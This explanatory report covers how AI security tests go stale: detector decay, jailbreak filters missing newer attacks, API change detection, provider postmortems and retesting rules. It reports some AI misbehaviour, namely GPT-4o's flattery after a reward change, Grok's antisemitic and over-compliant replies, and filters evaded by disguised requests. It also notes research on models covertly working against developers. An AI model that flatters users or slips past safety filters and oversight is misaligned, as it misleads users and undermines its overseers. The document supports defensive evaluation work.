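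For years, researchers usually tested malware detectors by splitting programs at random, regardless of date, into a training set and a test set. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024, extending a 2019 conference paper) compared this method with testing in time order, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. It scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Drebin, a well-known detector, scored 85 out of 100 with random splits, but 47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones.

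Random splits hide decay because malware comes in families of closely related programs. With a random split, the detector has probably trained on a relative of almost every test program. In real use, it must also classify programs from families that did not exist when it was trained. The random split also gave Drebin training data from all five years instead of one, so the 38-point gap may not be due to time alone.

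Test examples that duplicate training examples can also inflate scores. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examined detectors that read programs as images. In one standard collection, half of the test images had an identical or nearly identical copy in the training set. Keeping such copies out of the test set lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of seven collections. A shop that fine-tunes a filter on its old support tickets and tests it on a random sample of them could make both mistakes.

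Random splits can also hide which detector will stay accurate on newer programs. *EXE-Bench* (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on programs from 2017 or earlier. Two of them shared the top score of 0.99 on a random test set, but on programs from 2019 to 2022 one scored 0.78 and the other 0.52.

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 for *LAMDA*, the longest recent record. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for one type, LightGBM.

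| Apps tested | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Within three years, the detector went from missing almost no malware to missing about half of it, while its false alarms became slightly rarer. Anyone who judged it by complaints about blocked apps would have thought it was improving. Its scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. On an older collection of Android apps, the score for the same type of detector dropped from 86 to 67 in the first test period and then levelled off.

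Other detectors have decayed at very different speeds. In *Moirae* (2026), one Android detector's accuracy fell from 92% on 2017 apps to 62% on 2021 apps. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a Windows detector lost only about four points of F1 over roughly 18 months. These differences make it hard to justify any general estimate of how long a detector stays reliable, let alone a language model.

Fraud detectors show the same pattern. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports a detector whose average precision, which measures how well it ranks frauds above honest payments, was 0.925 on validation data and 0.537 on later transactions. Fraud was rarer in the later period, which lowers average precision even if the detector is equally good, so not all of the fall is decay. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector's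 F1 fell from an already low 27 to 20 over four successive periods. Retraining raised the scores somewhat but did not stop the decline.

### Safety filters and later attacks

In many AI services, a smaller model sits in front of the language model as a safety filter and labels messages as harmful or harmless. This filter is much like a malware detector, and attackers look for ways around both.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a filter on jailbreaks and ordinary messages from the first month of a ten-month period in 2023 and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The researchers reconstructed part of the timeline from the popularity of jailbreaks on a public website. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the filter, and attackers who deliberately worked against it would probably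 have done better.

When Piet and colleagues retrained their filter every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, its miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3% at a strict limit on false alarms. The same approach failed for malware. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) found that a Windows detector averaged an F1 of 66 without retraining and 61 at best when retrained on its own verdicts. With human labels for a tenth of the new programs, it reached 90. Piet and colleagues argue that the jailbreaks in their data changed slowly enough for the filter to recognise most new ones and learn from them. If a filter mistakes a completely new attack for an ordinary message, retraining on that verdict will reinforce the error.

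More recent evidence comes from a commercial filter that the security company Sangfor put into service on 30 March 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Sangfor employees, reports that 15 new kinds of threat required updates between April and June. On six of these, the original filter had F1 scores of 22 to 84, compared with 77 to 94 on six general safety benchmarks. The low scores show that serious gaps can appear within three months of release, but they don't measure the filter's average decline, because the researchers chose threats that had got past it.

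Those gaps hardly showed up in the general benchmarks. After six updates, the filter's score on the worst of the new threats had risen from 22 to 99, but none of its benchmark scores had changed by more than about three points. A team that reran only a standard benchmark could not have told the vulnerable filter from the repaired one.

The single F1 score was also misleading. The original filter's highest F1 score on the six threats was 84, for role-play messages. It caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. For requests for help with gambling, it caught only 43% of the harmful messages.

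An attacker could defeat an old filter with an even older method if the filter was not trained on it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a widely used filter blocked 72% of plain harmful requests. The filter blocked 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests when they were disguised with three methods absent from its training. The date of a filter's last update is therefore a poor guide to which attacks it covers.

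### What a drift index can detect

Since testing against new attacks takes work, a shop might hope to watch its incoming messages and test only when they change. A common measure for this is the population stability index. The shop sorts messages into categories and calculates

index = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

where e is a category's expected share of messages, taken from a baseline period, and a is its actual share now. The index is zero if no share has changed, and it grows as the shares move apart. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 need no action.

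Suppose risky requests rise from 10% to 20% of the shop's traffic, so all other requests fall from 90% to 80%. The index is

(0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20/0.10) + (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80/0.90) = 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081

This is below 0.1, so the monitor raises no alarm. But if the assistant fails on 3% of risky requests and the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, its daily failures have doubled from 30 to 60. The index is even less sensitive to rarer dangers. If risky requests rise fivefold, from 1% to 5% of traffic, it reaches only 0.066. Yet a harmless change can easily trigger the alarm. If delivery questions rise from 30% to 50% of messages before Christmas, the index is 0.17.

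A better threshold would depend on the number of messages. With two categories, a reliable baseline and 10,000 new messages, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.0001, so 0.081 is overwhelming evidence of a change. With ten categories and only 50 messages, chance alone produces an average of about 0.18, which probably helps explain the daily false alarms that Singh found with small samples.

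No threshold can help if the shares stay the same while the attacks improve. In tests by Nakash and colleagues, a jailbreak tailored to the policy worked twice as often as a generic one. If the shop's attackers all switched from the generic jailbreak to a tailored one, risky requests would still make up 10% of traffic and the index would be exactly zero. The index would also stay at zero if an employee edited the system prompt or the shop changed its returns policy.

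More sophisticated monitors can also miss problems. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when a message looks unusual, on their six new threats. Its detector never raised an alarm for two of them because the harmful messages looked like ordinary text. Minnei and colleagues used the right answers to measure drift, checking whether each feature of a program still pointed to the same verdict as before. Their drift score correlated with detection quality (0.58 on Android and 0.72 on Windows), but detectors with similar scores could still perform quite differently.

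Sangfor uses its own monitor only to find conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the filter's training data. The monitor groups similar conversations and passes groups of at least 30 to security staff, who decide whether they have found a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise. The shop could also use its monitor to find unfamiliar messages, then run them through a copy of the assistant and count the failures. An alarm would be a good reason to run a security test, but the shop shouldn't skip a test just because there was no alarm.

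## Changes observed in live AI services

Providers usually give each model behind an endpoint a version name, often with a date in it, and customers expect that name to refer to the same model next month. Researchers have recently found inexpensive ways for outsiders to check whether it does. Some providers have also published accounts of changes that went wrong.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

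Some endpoints return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with each reply. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a token with a 50% chance has a log probability of about −0.69. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes:

1. The monitor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. It repeats this many times, for example once an hour for a day.
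2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the monitor fills the gap with the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
3. It averages each token's log probability over the old requests, and again over the new ones.
4. It takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and averages these differences to get a distance S.
5. It pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups many times, and calculates S for each split. The share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

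The last step is a permutation test. Suppose two tokens have average log probabilities of −0.70 and −1.20 in the old replies and −0.75 and −1.10 in the new ones. The distance S is (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits produce a distance that large, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The monitor compares averages because log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, partly because of the batch effects that also make replies vary at temperature zero.

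A one-letter prompt can be enough to detect a change because fine-tuning usually shifts all the weights at least slightly, which changes the output probabilities for almost any prompt. To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by briefly fine-tuning them, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by the chance that it gives a changed model a larger distance than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for asking 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing longer answers to 25 prompts.

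The uncertainty intervals of the two best methods overlap, so the clearer advantage is cost. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly tracking with this method costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer answers. The method was also much more sensitive to some small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra test required the deletion of one in 16.

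LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. These training runs used at most 512 examples and a low learning rate, so a commercial LoRA fine-tune would probably be easier to detect.

Availability is a bigger limitation. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% returned log probabilities.

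### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes that needs only the text of the reply. The method searches for border inputs, which are prompts where the two top-scoring tokens are nearly tied. At low temperatures, the output for these prompts is very sensitive to small changes in the scores.

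Suppose two tokens are tied and a small change to the model raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which a tester would need a huge number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, which a few samples are enough to detect. If the first token's score had already been higher by 1, the model at this low temperature would have chosen it almost every time both before and after the change, so the tester would see no difference.

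The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change grows without limit if the prompt is a border input and shrinks to zero if it isn't. Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and small fluctuations between requests can tip a near-tie either way.

The monitor finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that receive more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. Each later check samples the same five inputs three times each, for a total of 15 requests, and measures how far the mix of answers has moved from the reference.

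Three samples from one prompt are too few to show that a model has changed. If an unchanged model is evenly split between two tokens, all three samples will match 25% of the time, which looks like a change. The chance that this happens for five independent prompts at once is about 0.1%.

On altered versions of nine open models, the method scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best rival that used only output text scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Using 2,000 prompts, the researchers found at least one border input for about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. The method fails when a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

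### Fingerprints from short answers

Stability Monitor compares a wider sample of behaviour. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe how it sends a fixed set of prompts, 800 short requests in total, and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content. These lists form a fingerprint of the endpoint. For each prompt, the system calculates

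energy distance = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new reply) − (average distance between two old replies) − (average distance between two new replies)

If nothing has changed, old and new replies are on average as far apart as two old ones, and the result is close to zero. The system adds up the distances for all prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value. It then accumulates evidence over successive fingerprints, much as a betting test does. When it declares a change, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

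In trials on their own server, the researchers changed the model family, the model version, the serving software, the numerical precision of the weights and the temperature, one at a time. Stability Monitor detected the first four changes on the next fingerprint, but it needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Log-probability tracking might never detect that drop, because it uses probabilities calculated before temperature is applied.

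Leshin and colleagues don't give a yearly cost. If each request used ten input tokens and five output tokens, a fingerprint would cost about 7 cents at the GPT-4.1 prices in the log-probability study. Taking a fingerprint every hour would cost about $630 a year, and taking one every four hours would cost about $160.

| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per check | Small change tested | Yearly cost, hourly checks |
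|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | 1 | One step of ordinary fine-tuning: usually detected | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First token of the reply, at temperature 0 | 15 | One step of fine-tuning: score of 0.87 | $2.20 |
| Stability Monitor | Short replies | 800 | Temperature 0.7 to 0.6: 18 fingerprints | About $630 (rough estimate) |

Stability Monitor was tested on different changes from the other two, so the table can't be used to rank all three by sensitivity. Stability Monitor costs more but is somewhat more convenient, because the same prompts work on every endpoint and remain usable after a change. A tester who relies on border inputs may have to search for new ones once a model has changed.

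### How often endpoints changed

From June to December 2025, the log-probability team monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers, each for under three months on average, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years. The team had no record of true changes to check against, so it set a cautious threshold. It flagged a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a typical factor of about 2.7. The table shows the 37 suspected changes by provider.

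| Provider | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
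| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

If changes arrive independently at a constant rate of 0.86 a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−0.86), or about 58%. This is a poor estimate of any one organization's risk because the rates differ so much between providers. The same formula gives 89% for Fireworks and 30% for xAI. The 58% is also too high as an average. Applying the formula to each provider separately and weighting the results by endpoint-years gives about 49%. This figure is lower because, at providers with many changes, several of them fall on endpoints that have already changed that year.

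The absence of observed changes at OpenAI is encouraging but not conclusive. By the rule of three, no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or a 35% chance that a given endpoint changes at least once in a year. The uncertainty may be larger because a provider can alter the servers behind many endpoints at once, which makes the 19 endpoints less informative than 19 independent ones.

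Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with publicly available weights. Several companies compete to serve the same open models, and each chooses its own hardware, software and numerical precision, so a service can change even though anyone can download the original model and serve it unchanged.

The border-input team found more frequent changes. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The rate is uncertain because there were so few changes, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 4.7. The researchers counted a change only if the answers had been steady for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after, so they would have missed brief faults and any changes near the start or end of the period. They chose mostly inexpensive endpoints, so the rate may not apply to the major developers' own services.

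In November 2025, Stability Monitor recorded an even wider range between providers of a single model, Kimi-K2. The endpoint of its developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, while at another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint triggered a change event. An endpoint that changes this often has no single behaviour for a security test to describe, so the tester would do better to spread the attempts over several days than to run them all in one afternoon.

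### Why a detected change is not a security result

Most of these suspected changes remain unconfirmed. When the log-probability team asked about some early ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In the border-input study, a public changelog confirmed one of the eight changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

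A shop that used the Mistral endpoint would have had a security result for a model that no longer answered its customers. Other alarms had much less serious causes. Parasail told Leshin and colleagues that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. At Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software splits text. None of the three monitors can tell these causes apart, and none of the teams measured attack success before and after a live change.

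Leshin and colleagues argue that earlier safety validation may no longer apply after a silent change. That is a sound reason to rerun the recorded attacks, but the evidence so far doesn't show how often such a change would raise their success rate.

A monitor that detects no change is also weak evidence of safety. If the provider loosened a filter that blocks dangerous messages before they reach the model, the monitor would still get the same reply to "x". A provider could also recognise the monitor's requests and answer them with the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to its reputation would make this unattractive. Ordinary restrictions can also prevent some checks. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there but not on OpenAI's own API, the interface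 through which software sends requests to a model.

### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

Unlike outside monitors, providers can explain what changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year, although Anthropic had not intended to change the models.

The longest fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a coming version with a much longer input limit. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made such misrouting far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on all platforms by 18 September.

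A monitor that sent one request an hour would probably have missed the early stage, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted. At that rate, the chance that a day's 24 requests would include at least one misrouted request is about 18%. The routing was also "sticky", so a customer whose first request reached a wrong server was likely to stay there. Two customers who ran the same test in the same hour could therefore have got different results.

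The second fault lasted from 25 August to 2 September and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third arose when Anthropic tried to fix an older rounding problem and the new code exposed a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes left out the most likely token. Anthropic withdrew the new code for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

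Anthropic reports that answers got worse and does not report weaker refusals, but the third fault shows how a purely technical error could affect security. If "cannot" is by far the most likely next word in a reply to a dishonest refund request, and the server drops it from the list of candidates, the assistant may well write "can" instead.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users did not expose the problem in time. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores hardly moved, and those scores were also noisy. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. Anthropic said it would now run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems,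 where a routing error can show up.

A similar report followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant to three changes in the software around the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make replies faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the assistant forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
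- On 16 April, it added a system prompt line that limited the length of replies, and removed it on 20 April because it had made the assistant worse at coding.

The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after removing lines one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. Small drops are hard to detect. If an edit lowered the success rate on a set of tasks from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 2,900 independent tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the reasoning bug because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it harder to reproduce.

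InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff were using different builds of the product from its customers. It also describes an audit of 6,852 session files by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who found that the assistant had become more likely to start editing code before investigating the problem. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm every detail, but the symptoms largely match. Laurenzo, an outsider with good records of real work, had found evidence of a change that Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce.

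The direct API was unaffected throughout, so a monitor that checked only the API would have detected no change. The shop therefore has to run its check through the same software its customers use.

### Altered prompts at xAI and an update at OpenAI

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on the social network X. According to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed that Grok was bringing up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. The heise online article *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the fault lasted a few hours and that xAI did not explain how the edit at first went unnoticed.

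Pre-release tests offer little protection against an employee who can skip them. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever modified Grok bypassed xAI's review process, and that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for another episode in February. The company promised to publish its prompts and prevent unreviewed edits. It also promised a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that its automatic systems miss, according to IT-Online.

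Less than two months later, a fault came from a different source, code that ran before the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* recounts that xAI updated this code on 7 July at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, and that Grok went on to post antisemitic replies. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the update was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model. A test of the model by itself would therefore have missed the fault. Musk said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", which would itself be a security failure, because users could manipulate the bot more easily.

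OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's best-known withdrawal, in which a newly trained update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, changed the system prompt late on the 27th to limit the harm, and began restoring the old version on the 28th, which took about a day. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including one that rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

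OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The users' approval is less reassuring because people tend to like being flattered. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the positive results. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

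OpenAI said it had made five major updates to this product since May 2024, each with new post-training and all under the name GPT-4o. The log-probability team found no changes at OpenAI's API endpoints, some of which carry a dated version name. Both can be true because a company can keep a dated API model fixed while regularly changing the model in its consumer app.

Scheduled tests would often have missed the shorter faults. A weekly test at a fixed hour has about a 10% chance of falling within a 16-hour fault and a 57% chance of falling within a four-day one. User complaints helped expose Grok's altered prompt in May, the flattering GPT-4o, and both sets of faults at Anthropic. But people complain about bad or bizarre answers, whereas a customer who discovers that a shop's assistant has become easier to cheat has an incentive not to report it.

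### Election answers and the choice of interface

Even after a large test of a live service, it can be unclear which system the testers examined. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned repeated tests of seven AI services, using questions that voters type into Google. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, counts 151,872 answers by late October. In a sample from that month, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

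Anthropic set out its election measures in spring 2026 in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). It later objected, in NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), that the researchers had sent part of their questions through its API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that in a separate internal study it had found Claude's answers through the API and the website comparable.

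Both statements could be true, because a safeguard may exist on only one interface and still make little difference to the answers to these questions. But the comparison was internal, and its value depends on how many answers it covered. If the testers had checked 100 answers through each interface, with an error rate of about a third, they could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. The dispute probably would not have arisen if they had collected every answer the way voters do, but automated tests of websites are slower and harder to standardise.

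Live services can also change during a study. In one study described by CyberScoop, Google's AI gave written summaries for election questions in the first round. In February 2026, before the second round, it began giving only links to users in incognito mode. Gardner reports that in October the tested services sharply reduced their use of social media as a source. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the October error rate may already have been out of date when NPR published it.

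Asking the same questions repeatedly reveals changes in live AI services. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily for about four months. Using fixed questions made the results from different dates directly comparable, but the researchers could not adapt the questions to new events or to the models' answers.

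## When to repeat the assessment: rules, triggers and costs

Most rules on security testing set a deadline for repeating the test. Several also name changes that require a new test sooner. The rules differ most in their criteria for which changes count, and these criteria are important for a model that can change without the knowledge of the organization using it.

### Which changes count under existing rules

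The shop probably already follows one such rule because it takes card payments. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires a penetration test from outside the network at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change, according to the unofficial copy in WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*. The tester may be an employee but must be organisationally independent. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* gives the same interval and trigger for tests from inside the network.

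The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?* lists six kinds of activity that may count as a significant change, including new or replaced software in systems that handle card data, changes in how account data flows, and changes to outside providers or the services they supply. Each company must judge whether a listed activity is significant in its own case.

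A new model behind the provider's endpoint could fall under the item on outside providers if the assistant can reach the payment systems, but the shop can't judge a change it doesn't know about. An edit to the system prompt doesn't fit neatly under any of the six items, and a new refund trick posted on a forum isn't a change to the shop's systems.

The standard has a lower threshold for retesting the separation between a service provider's card systems and the rest of its network. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* explains that providers using this separation must test it every six months and after any change to the separation method, significant or not.

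The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If an outside body has certified the system, the certificate also expires after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

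These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A refund assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the shop would be using the definition voluntarily.

For a retrained model, a definition based on consequences is somewhat circular. The shop needs a new assessment only if the update has affected security, but it usually has to test the new version to find out.

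Under the Act, a change to a system that keeps learning after release does not count as a substantial modification if the provider described the change and its effect on performance in the original assessment. US medical-device law has a more developed version of this idea. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, it has been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and what effects it might have. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review, as long as it follows the plan.

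Such a plan lets people debate what matters before anyone has a new version to sell. It works less well for a shop that rents its model, because the shop can't list the changes its provider will make. The shop can still decide in advance which tests a new version must pass. These tests should include a comparison with every earlier approved version, since simulations of medical software have shown that small permitted losses can add up.

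The EU's code of practice covers developers of general-purpose models, such as the shop's provider. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI will reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The integration trigger is useful for the shop too, because connecting a model to a refund tool can create a risk without changing the model's weights.

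General guidance on AI security is less exact about timing. Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends testing before deployment and regularly during operation, but gives no interval. Illinois's frontier AI law, signed in July 2026, is more specific and requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

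| Rule | Fixed interval | Change that counts |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, penetration test | 12 months | A significant upgrade or change |
| PCI DSS, network separation at service providers | 6 months | Any change to the method of separation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Certificates expire after 4 or 5 years at most | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, as OpenAI applies them | 6 months, for the most capable models | New capabilities from further training, or riskier integrations |
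| US medical devices | No general date for retesting | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it |
| UK code of practice | None | A major update |

Four of the six combine a set date for reassessment with a trigger for reassessing after a change. The date covers changes that nobody noticed or thought important, and the trigger covers changes that can't wait until then.

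### Reviews inside the laboratories

Companies that train AI models change them far more often than once a year, so they have begun to tie reviews to stages of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes (closed environments with restricted access). OpenAI's employees then use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to outside users. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

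Here, wider access triggers a review, whether or not the weights have changed. Each review assesses whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. The shop could apply the same principle. If its assistant has spent six months drafting replies for staff to check, letting it answer customers directly would be a reason to reassess it, even with the same model and prompt.

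OpenAI also tests some protections continuously by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside the sandboxes, or to contact agents that OpenAI has isolated them from. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those common in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI.

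OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the company sets those standards itself and decides whether a model meets them. Its internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, including after deployment. A customer can't tell from this wording how often either happens.

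### Evaluators with a desk at the company

One response to that problem is to let outsiders work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators get weaker terms; SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

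Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station in the largest banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company wants outside evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Independence is the hardest of these to establish while Anthropic, unlike a regulated bank, chooses its own examiners.

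OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

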